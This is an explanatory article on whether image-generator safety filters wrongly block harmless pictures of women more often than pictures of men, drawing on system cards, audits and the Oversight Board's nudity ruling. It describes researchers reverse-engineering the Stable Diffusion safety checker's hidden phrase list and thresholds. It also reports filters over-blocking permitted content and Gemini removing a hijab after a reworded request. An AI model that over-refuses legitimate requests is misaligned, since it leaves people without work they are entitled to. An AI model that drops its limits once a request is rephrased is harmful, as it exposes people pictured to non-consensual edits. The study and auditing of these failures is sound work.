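# Gendered false positives in image-generation safety filters

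## How image-generator safety filters work and what a wrongful block is

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The companies that run them add safety filters, which stop, alter or remove content that breaks company rules on nudity, violence and other subjects. No filter is perfect, so some forbidden pictures get through and some harmless requests or pictures are stopped. Stopping a harmless one is called a wrongful block or, in statistics, a false positive.

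In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described asking the company's gpt-image-2 model for six pictures of a goth-themed TV aerobics show led by two "girls" in black spandex leotards. The prompt included the word "non-sexual". The service returned no pictures, only an error that gave the category as "sexual" and the stage as "output", meaning that the request had passed but the filter had stopped the finished pictures. The same prompt in ChatGPT produced the picture at once. Another developer in the thread complained of refusals for prompts as plain as a woman getting ready for a party. On Google's forum, in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user of that generator reported that text prompts containing "bikini" or "nightgown" also failed.

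Complaints like these are weak evidence. The aerobics developer never saw the blocked pictures, which may have been more revealing than the prompt suggested. The words "girls" and "petite" could have led the generator to draw people who looked underage. The developer also did not report trying the same request with two men. Researchers can still test whether safety filters block harmless pictures of women, dancers and bodies more often than comparable pictures of men, and whether the rate also differs by race or body type. Most of the strong evidence comes from tests on photographs and from social-media moderation. Few studies have directly tested current generators by changing only the gender in the prompt.

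### Where a filter can stop a picture

The earliest filtering happens before the generator is trained, when developers run safety classifiers on the pictures they have collected and discard those that score too high. A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a text or picture is to break a rule. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* records that the company tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent material from the training data for DALL·E 3, an older generator. Filtering training data can also discard harmless pictures, without producing an error message. The generator then has fewer examples of some kinds of people or clothing to learn from, which affects whom it later draws.

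The remaining checks run each time somebody asks for a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes one set of these checks. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if the two conflict. (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, from April 2026, described text classifiers at this point.) A request that passes goes to the image system. There, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all the text and any uploaded pictures before generation starts, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

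The check on uploads exists because people also use these systems to edit photographs. The monitor has to assess the instruction and the photograph together, because "take off the jacket" is innocent when the photograph shows a jacket on a chair but may not be when it shows a colleague. This check can block a harmless holiday photograph before the generator has drawn anything.

OpenAI has since launched a newer version and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so details of the stack may have changed. In the cards for 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI reports how much forbidden content gets past the checks when testers try to provoke it, but not how often the checks block harmless requests.

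A request can fail without an error message. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn a request for forbidden content into a safe picture. If such a model misjudged a harmless request for a dancer in a leotard, the user might get a dancer in a tracksuit, and an auditor who counted only errors would record a success. According to the developer in *API Issue*, a request for several pictures also sometimes returns fewer than requested, with no reason given. An auditor therefore has to count the pictures that arrive and look at them.

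Wrongful blocks can also accumulate across checks. A plain text request to Images 2.5 must pass three: the policy check, the monitor's check on the input and the monitor's check on the output. Suppose that, of all harmless requests, the first check would stop 1%, the second 1% and the third 2%. The generator would wrongly block 2% of harmless requests if these errors overlapped completely, and 4% if they never overlapped. A test of the output classifier alone would show 2% in either case, which is one reason to test the classifier and the whole generator separately.

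### How a classifier reaches a decision

Companies publish little about how their current classifiers work. The best documented case is an older one, the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released openly in 2022. The checker's code was public but undocumented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what the checker does and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

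The checker is built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and texts in one space. CLIP has one component for pictures and another for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding (768 numbers in the version that Stable Diffusion uses). OpenAI trained the two components together so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. For example, a photograph of a horse is placed near the words "a photograph of a horse". The checker measures nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

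After Stable Diffusion generates an image, its safety checker computes the image's embedding and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase. Each phrase has its own similarity threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the image's similarity to any phrase exceeds that phrase's threshold, the user receives a black rectangle instead of the image.

The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the phrases behind them, to spare users the explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the phrases by running long lists of common and obscene words through CLIP and looking for exact matches. The other two later came from a list kept by LAION, an organisation that builds open image datasets. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and none concerns violence. They include "nude", "porn" and "nsfw" ("not safe for work", a label usually used for sexual content and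 sometimes for violence). Four refer to breasts or nipples, one to male genitals and one to female genitals.

Three further embeddings stand for what Rando and colleagues call "special care" concepts: "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". Two of them name girls and none names boys. They do not block anything by themselves. When a picture comes close enough to one of them, the checker adds 0.01 to the picture's similarity with each of the 17 phrases, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The whole rule fits on one line:

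block the picture if sᵢ + a > tᵢ for any phrase i

Here sᵢ is the picture's similarity to phrase i, tᵢ is the threshold for that phrase, and a is 0.01 if the picture has triggered a special care concept and 0 otherwise. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, passes if it triggers no special care concept. If it also has a similarity of 0.21 to "young girl", whose threshold is 0.20, the sum becomes 0.195 and the checker blocks it. The 0.01 adjustment is a quarter of the range of the 17 thresholds, which span only 0.04. A harmless picture of a young-looking dancer in a leotard could plausibly be blocked only because of this adjustment. We would have to measure whether women lose more pictures this way, because the list of phrases isn't enough to show it.

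This procedure tests whether CLIP places a picture close to a word, which depends on whatever associations CLIP absorbed in training, so it can't establish whether anyone in the picture is naked. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit, because CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to "nsfw". The checker blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", so gender alone made no visible difference on that prompt. However, they were collecting examples, and it was later researchers who set out to estimate error rates.

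Newer systems replace the list of phrases with a model that works from a written policy. The monitor in Images 2.5 examines the prompt and the picture together, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the user's intent as well as the rules. In principle, such a model can distinguish a dance class from a striptease even when the clothing is identical. However, in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a pair of models that classify content by reasoning from a policy, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. Policy-based monitors also change what an auditor has to record. The Stable Diffusion checker always gives the same verdict on a given picture, but a monitor that also weighs the prompt may pass the picture under one request and block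 it under another, so the auditor needs to record both the prompt and the picture.

### Error rates and thresholds

An auditor can count a filter's errors without knowing how it works, provided that somebody has first decided which items are harmless. In an invented example, an auditor sends 1,200 requests through a filter.

| | Filter stops it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (1,000 requests) | 30 | 970 |
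| Rule-breaking (200 requests) | 180 | 20 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter stops, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking items that get through, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The block rate is the share of all items, harmless or rule-breaking, that the filter stops, here 210 of 1,200, or 17.5%.

The false positive rate differs from the share of blocks that are wrongful, though people sometimes confuse the two. In the table, the wrongful share is 30 of 210 blocks, or one in seven. This share depends heavily on what users ask for. If only 20 of the requests had broken the rules and the filter had kept the same two error rates, it would have made 18 correct blocks and 30 wrongful ones, so most blocks would have been mistakes.

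Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a request is blocked. Suppose the filter in the table has a threshold of 0.5, and the operator lowers it to 0.4. The filter now blocks 192 of the rule-breaking requests, so the miss rate falls from 10% to 4%. It also blocks 65 of the harmless ones, so the false positive rate rises from 3% to 6.5%. Raising the threshold does the opposite. With a given classifier, the operator can only trade one error for the other, and reducing both takes a better classifier. Users who see no score may still have a coarse control over strictness. The developer with the aerobics show had set OpenAI's "moderation" option to "low", but the filter still blocked the pictures.

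Comparing women with men requires splitting the table by gender and comparing false positive rates, because block rates can differ even when harmless requests face the same risk of being blocked. Suppose that the 1,000 harmless requests are split evenly between women and men, but 150 of the 200 rule-breaking requests concern women. If the filter has a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 10% for both groups, it blocks 150 of the 650 requests for women (23%) and 60 of the 550 requests for men (11%). The block rate for women is about twice as high, although the filter wrongly blocks the same share of harmless requests in each group.

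A biased filter could produce the same totals. The 30 wrongful blocks might consist of 20 among the 500 harmless requests for images of women and 10 among the 500 for images of men, giving false positive rates of 4% and 2%. An auditor can report that gap as a difference of 2 percentage points or as a ratio of 2 to 1. If the threshold is lowered as before, and the 65 wrongful blocks consist of 40 for women and 25 for men, the rates rise to 8% and 5%. The difference grows to 3 points but the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, so one auditor could report that the gap had widened and another, using the same data, that it had narrowed.

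Ratios also look dramatic when both rates are very low. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless pictures of women and 0.1% of those of men has the same 2 to 1 ratio as one that blocks 40% and 20%, though few users of the first filter would notice. On a large service, even the small gap affects many pictures. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If a billion harmless requests a week were for pictures of women, a wrongful block rate 0.1 percentage points higher would stop another million pictures.

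## Deciding which blocks are wrong

All of these rates depend on the rule an auditor uses to decide which pictures the filter should have passed. Two auditors who apply different rules to the same blocks can reach opposite conclusions about bias.

In the simplest case, the rule treats women and men alike and the classifier applies it badly. The Stable Diffusion checker was plainly wrong to block swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump, because none of them was explicit. Blocking a picture of a ballet class under a ban on exposed genitals would be the same kind of mistake.

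A block is harder to judge when the rule itself differs by sex. Some platforms forbid bare female chests but allow bare male ones. If a filter enforcing such a rule blocks an image of a topless woman on a beach but allows one of a topless man, it has done what its operator wanted, so the block is wrong only if the rule is wrong.

A rule can also be too vague to determine whether a block was wrong. A ban on "suggestive" pictures leaves the decision to the people who label them, who may call the same pose suggestive in a woman and athletic in a man. Developers also train classifiers on such labels, so the filter can reproduce the labelers' habits.

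### Sex in the label lists

Some detection tools use different labels for men's and women's bodies. NudeNet, an open-source detector that researchers often use to find nudity in generated pictures, locates body parts and assigns each part one of 18 labels. It has separate labels for exposed female and male breasts, but only the female breast has a label for when it is covered. The labels for genitals follow the same pattern. An operator who wants a very strict filter can therefore use NudeNet's labels to block women's clothed chests but not men's.

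NudeNet also has to infer sex from appearance, so an error about sex can cause a false nudity detection. If it misclassifies a bare-chested man with long hair as a woman, it may label his chest as an exposed female breast.

Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, ranks its labels by severity as well. In version 7 of its moderation labels, "Exposed Female Nipple" falls under the top-level category "Explicit", along with exposed genitals. "Exposed Male Nipple" falls under a milder category for non-explicit nudity, next to "Bare Back". Amazon lets customers decide which labels to block, but a customer who blocks only the "Explicit" category adopts Amazon's distinction between female and male nipples.

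### The Oversight Board's decision on bare chests

The most detailed public argument about such a rule concerns Instagram, which Meta owns. In January 2023 the Oversight Board, an outside body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on two photographs posted by a US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The captions discussed raising money for one partner's top surgery, an operation that creates a flatter chest. Tape covered the nipples in one photograph and hands covered them in the other. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation, but restored them and called the removals errors after the board took up the cases.

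The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes the rules that Meta's reviewers had to apply. The nudity policy banned "uncovered female nipples", with exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, medical contexts and protest, and internal guidance added at least 18 more factors. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, reviewers had to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule. But Meta allowed bare nipples when a post made clear that the person was non-binary, so the same picture could be acceptable from a non-binary person and forbidden from a cisgender woman.

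A classifier that sees only the picture can't apply a rule like that. Generated pictures make the problem worse because the person doesn't exist and has no gender identity beyond what the prompt mentions.

The solicitation policy was vaguer. It covered posts that combined an offer or request with something "sexually suggestive", such as a pose, but the public version didn't specify which poses counted. The internal list of those poses included female breasts covered by hands or objects, which the nudity policy allowed. Human reviewers had cleared both photographs before other reviewers removed them.

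The Oversight Board also cited Meta's figures for April to June 2022, when Meta reversed 21% of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed. This is not a false positive rate, because it excludes removals that nobody appealed and harmless pictures that stayed up. Meta also judged the appeals by its own policy, so removing a topless photograph of a woman under the ban on female nipples would not count as an error, even if the ban was unfair.

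The board asked Meta to assess the effects on human rights fully, then adopt nudity criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender identity. Within days, a spokesperson said Meta was reviewing the request, according to NDTV's *Meta Reviews Adult Nudity Policy After Transgender User's Photos Removed*. In its quarterly update of May 2023, Meta (2023) classed its response as "implementing in part". It planned a narrower, internal review, still at an early stage, and the ban remained in place. In the November update, Meta (2023) described a news photograph from a Mayan village that showed a mother's nipples. Meta would ordinarily have removed the photograph but made a narrow exception.

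### Enforcement or bias?

Suppose an image generator adopts Meta's rule, and its filter blocks an image of a topless woman but allows one of a topless man. On one view, the filter worked because it correctly enforced the operator's rule, and calling the block an error would lead engineers to retrain the classifier unnecessarily.

Sex-specific rules also have defenders on their merits. Some board members doubted that Meta could deal with intimate pictures shared without consent unless its nudity policy took sex into account. The board's decision cites surveys in which women made up 90% of the victims. Other members argued that human rights law permits distinctions by sex if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate, and that a neutral policy might itself cause harm.

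The opposing view is that the rule itself is biased, and an audit that takes the rule as given will miss that bias. An operator could ban pictures of women in shorts, enforce the ban perfectly and report no gender gap. The board members who wanted a neutral rule objected to the stereotype behind Meta's distinction. In the decision as a whole, the board criticised the assumption that women's breasts are sexual by default, and Meta's growing list of exceptions suggests that they often aren't. The board also pointed to milder measures, such as warning screens and age limits, and to Meta's separate policy on intimate pictures shared without consent.

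The argument from consent only partly carries over to image generators. It is strong when somebody uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the generator to remove her clothes, but much weaker when the prompt describes an imaginary woman on a beach, because no real person's consent is missing. The operator may still worry that the imaginary woman looks underage.

An auditor can score the filter against both rules without settling this dispute first. The score against the operator's rule measures how accurately the classifier applies that rule, and the score against a neutral rule measures whether the filter blocks pictures of women more often than pictures of men that show the same amount of body. The two scores can be very different, as in this invented example.

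An auditor sends 400 beach pictures of adults through a filter, 200 of women and 200 of men. In each group, 150 people have their chests covered and 50 are bare-chested. The filter blocks all 50 pictures of bare-chested women and 3 of the other 150, for a total of 53. It blocks 1 picture of a bare-chested man and 3 of the other 150, for a total of 4.

| Rule on bare chests | Harmless pictures of women blocked | Harmless pictures of men blocked | Gap |
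|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden for women only | 3 of 150 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0 points |
| Allowed for everyone | 53 of 200 (26.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24.5 points |
| Forbidden for everyone | 3 of 150 (2%) | 3 of 150 (2%) | 0 points |

How many of the filter's 57 blocks are wrong depends on the rule about bare chests. If they are banned only for women, the filter looks perfectly fair. If they are allowed for everyone, it wrongly blocks more than a quarter of the pictures of women.

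The last row shows the results under a rule that bans all bare chests, regardless of sex. The false positive rates for women and men match, but the miss rates differ sharply. The filter catches all 50 bare-chested women and lets through 49 of the 50 bare-chested men. An auditor who reported only false positives would overlook this unequal treatment.

### A line drawn at skin

Nudity rules also reflect a choice about which parts of the body need protection. On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a small test by its reporter Johana Bhuiyan, which SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts. Bhuiyan asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Google's Gemini first refused, citing consent, but uncovered the woman's hair when asked to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't edit pictures,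 replied that it would not have made the change even if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that a hijab covers the head, whereas without the dress the woman's body would be on show. Grok refused less firmly, offering a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) likewise reports that the chatbots refused "some" requests to remove dresses.

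The results suggest that these systems refuse requests when they involve exposing skin. The evidence is weak because the test used only a few pictures and a chatbot's explanation of a refusal may not match the actual cause. The test would also need a matching request, such as taking off a man's shirt, to show whether the systems apply the same limit to men.

An auditor would classify the hijab request as harmless or forbidden depending on the rule. Gemini's first refusal was a wrongful block if the rule is about exposed skin. If the rule is against removing clothes that people wear for modesty or religion, the refusal was correct, and ChatGPT and Grok wrongly allowed the edit.

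In a letter published in Dawn as *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, 22 of which replaced the hijab with generated hair. This tested the images the tools produce, not their safety filters.

### How much raters disagree

If a rule is vague, the labels depend on who applies it. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured how much, using DIVE, a dataset they built from 1,000 generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. The pictures came from an earlier contest in which people tried to get harmful pictures out of innocent-looking prompts. The researchers recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 raters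 scored each picture from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

Agreement between raters was low, at 0.24 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters would probably agree more on ordinary pictures, because the researchers deliberately favoured ones that had split an earlier panel. But an audit of "suggestive" content has to label borderline pictures like these.

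The average scores differed by group:

| Raters | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Women gave higher harm scores than men, and the difference between Black and White raters was larger. Both gaps shrank by more than half when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the picture, so the scores depend on the wording of the question as well as the choice of raters.

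The gender difference is small compared with the overall disagreement among raters. Agreement was 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, so an auditor can't get consistent labels by recruiting only women or only men. Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, about the size that companies use. Out of 250 to 450 pictures in each category of harm, panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 that panels of men would probably have passed. Adding women to a panel would therefore, if anything, increase the number of flagged pictures and reduce the number of blocks that count as wrongful.

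These figures concern the gender of the raters. They don't show whether raters judge a picture of a woman more harshly than the same picture of a man, which is what auditors checking for gender bias most need to know. The raters were also judging harm in general, including stereotypes, rather than whether a picture broke a nudity rule.

The study then compared three existing sources of safety labels. Raters trained in safety policy had called 24% of the pictures unsafe by majority vote. Two openly available classifiers, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, called 34% and 25% unsafe. ShieldGemma and the trained raters often flagged different pictures, even though their totals were nearly equal. Of the 300 pictures in the sexually explicit category, all three sources called 115 safe and 51 unsafe, and they disagreed on the other 134 (45%). An auditor who treated one source as the standard would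 find many errors in the other two, and which pictures counted as errors would depend on the source chosen.

All three missed many pictures that the diverse raters found biased, and generally missed fewer that the raters found sexually explicit. The comparison gives no false positive rates, so it can't show whether either classifier wrongly blocks pictures of women.

### A labelling procedure

The auditor should write down the content rule before seeing what the filter blocks. The rule needs to name body parts, clothing and acts, because raters can check a picture against "no visible nipples on anyone" but would have to guess what "nothing suggestive" covers. If the operator's rule differs by sex, the auditor should write a second version that doesn't and have raters label every picture under both.

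At least five people should then label each picture independently, without knowing the filter's verdict. The panel should include women and men from several ethnic groups, and the auditor should record who gave which label. Raters should say whether the picture breaks the written rule and, separately, whether they find it offensive. They should see the picture first without its prompt and then with it. The DIVE raters saw the picture and prompt together, and Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

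Some of the pictures should come in pairs that have the same pose, clothing and setting and differ only in the person's apparent gender. Each rater should see only one picture from each pair, so that nobody notices the comparison. If raters say that 12% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men break the rule, the labels are already biased, and a filter that copied them would look accurate when tested against them.

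Finally, the auditor should publish the raters' disagreement along with the result. A majority vote labels a picture "harmless" whether the raters split 3–2 or all agreed. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of the unanimously harmless pictures of each sex, but among the pictures with a 3–2 vote for "harmless", it blocks 30% of those of women and 10% of those of men. One pooled rate for each sex would show a gender gap, but not that the whole gap comes from pictures the raters disagreed on.

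## Testing a classifier on harmless pictures

Once people have agreed which pictures are harmless, an auditor can run them through a safety classifier and count every flag as a false positive. In the main published test of this kind, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people and compared false positive rates by perceived gender, skin tone and age. All three classifiers are several years old, so the rates are out of date, but auditors can still copy the method and learn from its weaknesses.

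### The classifiers and the photographs

Leu and colleagues chose classifiers that others had already used for filtering, and ran them without retraining. NSFW-CNN is a neural network that scores a picture in five categories: porn, hentai, "sexy", drawings and neutral. The researchers counted a picture as flagged only if its porn score exceeded 0.7, regardless of its "sexy" score. The LAION classifier feeds a picture's CLIP embedding into a small network, which gives one score, again with a threshold of 0.7. LAION trained the network on about 242,000 pictures and offered the classifier to people who wanted to filter its LAION-5B dataset. The Stable Diffusion checker, which compares a picture with 17 stored phrases, is the only one of the three that came with an image generator.

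The photographs came from two collections. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) holds about 3 million captioned pictures gathered from the web by a program. Microsoft's MSCOCO holds about 200,000 pictures with labels for the objects in them. Other researchers had already labelled the people in part of each collection. The GCC labels come from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023). Three crowdworkers judged each person's gender, skin tone and age from a picture cropped so that the setting would not influence them, and the majority judgment became the label.

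Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label, such as all women. That left 11,106 GCC pictures and 11,628 MSCOCO pictures for the comparison by gender. They added 11,685 pictures without people as a control. The audit treated everything in both collections as harmless and did not label each photograph against a written rule. GCC's makers had already filtered out pornography.

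### Women and men

The false positive rates by perceived gender were:

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

The LAION classifier flagged nearly one in five GCC pictures of women, 28 times the rate for men. On MSCOCO, it flagged about one in twenty pictures of women, six times the rate for men. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged pictures of women about a third more often than pictures of men on GCC and equally often on MSCOCO.

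How much more often NSFW classifiers flag women than men depends on the classifier and the test pictures. The largest gap, 17.9 percentage points, came from a tool meant for cleaning datasets, though some people quote it as evidence about image generators. The checker that shipped with a generator had a gap of 1.4 points on the same photographs.

On MSCOCO, the checker flagged pictures of women and men at equal rates (45 of 3,611 and 99 of 8,017). With so few flags, a true gap of about 0.4 percentage points in either direction could be missed by chance, so this result doesn't prove that the checker is neutral on such pictures.

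The GCC gap has a different problem, because the women and men in those pictures are doing different things. Garcia and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as doing sports. A classifier that flagged only posed pictures, at the same rate for both sexes, would flag women about twice as often as men. That could explain all of the Stable Diffusion checker's gap on GCC, but it is far too small a difference to explain the LAION classifier's ratio of 28 to 1. Clothing may also differ between the women and men, but nobody labelled it.

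The assumption that every photograph is harmless can be tested in the same way. If some of the flagged GCC pictures of women did break a reasonable nudity rule, and none of the flagged pictures of men did, about 60 such pictures among the checker's 224 flags would be enough to remove its gender gap. Removing the LAION classifier's gap would take about 726 among its 748 flags. Leu and colleagues looked through the flagged pictures and found that most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The LAION classifier's gap is therefore almost certainly real, but the checker's gap on GCC is much less certain.

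Two of the published totals need correcting. Leu and colleagues report that the LAION classifier flagged 834 GCC pictures, but their rates for women and men imply only about 795. Even if all 39 missing flags were on pictures of men, the men's rate would rise only to 1.2%, and the women's rate would still be 15 times as high.

The other error is in the rate for the control pictures. NSFW-CNN flagged 10 of the 11,685, or 0.09%, but Leu and colleagues printed 0.397%. They concluded from this that the classifier did about as well on MSCOCO's pictures of people as on pictures without people. It actually flagged the MSCOCO pictures about five times as often as the controls. The LAION classifier flagged only one control picture, so its errors, too, are strongly linked to the presence of people. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 131 (1.1%), close to its rate on MSCOCO.

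### Skin tone and the problem of small groups

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, on both collections. Multiplying the published GCC rates by the size of each group recovers the number of pictures behind them:

| Classifier | Lighter skin (8,607 pictures) | Darker skin (1,048 pictures) | 95% interval for darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 63 flagged (0.73%) | 1 flagged (0.10%) | 0.02% to 0.54% |
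| LAION classifier | 719 flagged (8.35%) | 20 flagged (1.91%) | 1.2% to 2.9% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 447 flagged (5.19%) | 17 flagged (1.62%) | 1.0% to 2.6% |

The last column is not in the original paper. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The intervals here use Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

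Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the LAION classifier, p is 20/1,048 and n is 1,048, which gives an interval of 1.2% to 2.9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are very few flags. For NSFW-CNN's single flag, it gives a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

The LAION classifier's rate for lighter skin has an interval of 7.8% to 9.0%, far above the range for darker skin, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. NSFW-CNN's result is less certain, because its interval for lighter skin starts at 0.57%, just above the top of the range for darker skin, and three more flagged pictures of darker-skinned people would have quadrupled their rate. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the groups are so unequal.

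The difference between skin tones may also reflect gender. If fewer of the darker-skinned people were women, a classifier that reacted only to gender would flag the darker-skinned group less. For the LAION classifier, this could explain the whole difference only if about 7% of the darker-skinned pictures showed women. Garcia and colleagues counted 823 Black women in GCC, and Black people were at most 10% of the 35,347 people labelled, so at least 23% of them were women. This is a rough check because ethnicity and skin tone are different labels, but it suggests that gender explains at most part of the difference. Leu and colleagues did not publish separate rates for darker-skinned women and men, and with 20 flags in total, they could not have learned much from them.

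A classifier may flag fewer harmless pictures of darker-skinned people because it is worse at detecting nudity on them. It would then also miss more of the explicit pictures of them, so a lower false positive rate doesn't show that the classifier works better on darker skin.

### Age

Only the GCC pictures had age labels. The rates were:

| Classifier | 0–14 years | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
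| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

Leu and colleagues' commentary doesn't match this table. They write that NSFW-CNN and the LAION classifier flagged children most, and that the Stable Diffusion checker flagged young adults most. In the table, the Stable Diffusion checker flagged children most and the LAION classifier flagged young adults most. The table is probably right, because the checker becomes stricter when a picture comes close to phrases such as "young child", which would raise its rate for children. They also write in the conclusion that the one classifier that didn't flag children most ranked them second. In the table, that is the LAION classifier, and it ranks children third, well behind young adults.

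Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies who were undressed or wearing only a nappy. An operator with a strict rule about undressed children might want to block these pictures, so the false-positive rates for children depend heavily on the operator's rule.

The oldest group has only 223 pictures. Two classifiers flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 13, and the interval for its true rate, 3.4% to 9.7%, easily includes its rate for people aged 30 to 64.

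The labels add uncertainty that these intervals don't include. Agreement among the GCC crowdworkers (where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.89 for gender, 0.59 for lighter or darker skin and 0.44 for age. Random labelling errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true differences by skin tone and age may be larger than the measured ones.

### What the heat maps point to

Leu and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a picture triggered the flags. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions with the most influence on a network's output. For the other two classifiers they used RISE, which hides random patches of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how the result changes. If hiding a face makes the score drop sharply, the face appears red on the resulting map.

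NSFW-CNN's maps of wrongly flagged pictures often highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether the network had linked open mouths with sex or was reacting to close-ups with a lot of skin. The LAION classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every example. In one picture, a woman stood beside a man showing much more skin, but the map highlighted her face. The few men the classifiers flagged often had features that people associate with femininity.

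The Stable Diffusion checker reacted less strongly to women's faces, but it flagged foods such as sausages, bananas and doughnuts. In pictures of people eating, the maps highlighted the food instead of the mouth. Leu and colleagues guessed that some of the 17 phrases described objects of similar shape, and the list that Rando and colleagues recovered does include terms for male and female genitals.

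The maps are suggestive, but they come from selected examples. Leu and colleagues do not report how many flagged pictures had a highlighted face, or whether faces also dominated the maps of pictures that passed. The maps may highlight the face in every photograph of a person. A better test would be to cover or swap the faces in a few hundred flagged pictures, run the classifier again and count how many flags disappear.

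### Pictures that should have been stopped

Leu and colleagues did not measure miss rates, explaining that reliable collections of explicit pictures were lacking and that downloading and keeping such material raised ethical problems. Without them, we can't tell whether NSFW-CNN's false positive rate is low because it separates explicit pictures from harmless ones well or because its threshold is lenient.

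In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report how the Stable Diffusion checker performed on pictures from a contest they ran, which later provided the pictures for DIVE. Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and picture from DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and five trained raters judged each pair. The checker flagged about 4% of the pictures the raters considered safe and only 40% of those they considered unsafe.

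The 60% overstates how badly the checker does its own job, because the contest favoured difficult cases and also covered violence, hate and stereotypes, while the checker looks only for sexual content. But at least three raters called 769 of the pictures sexually explicit, and the checker flagged only about 448 pictures of any kind. Even if all of those were sexually explicit, it missed more than 40% of the explicit pictures.

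Quaye and colleagues ran the same pictures through seven proprietary image classifiers that together covered several kinds of harm. These missed only 14% of the unsafe pictures but flagged about 13% of the safe ones, three times the checker's rate. The checker would have looked better in an audit that measured only false positives.

### Nudes in art

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, measured both kinds of error on pictures that contain nudity. They took 3,173 artworks that the online collection WikiArt had tagged as male or female nudes, and 143 contemporary works that social-media platforms had removed. They counted all of these as safe because they hold that platforms should not censor artistic nudity. For comparison, they collected 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. Under a rule against all nudity, most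 of the study's "false positives" would be correct blocks.

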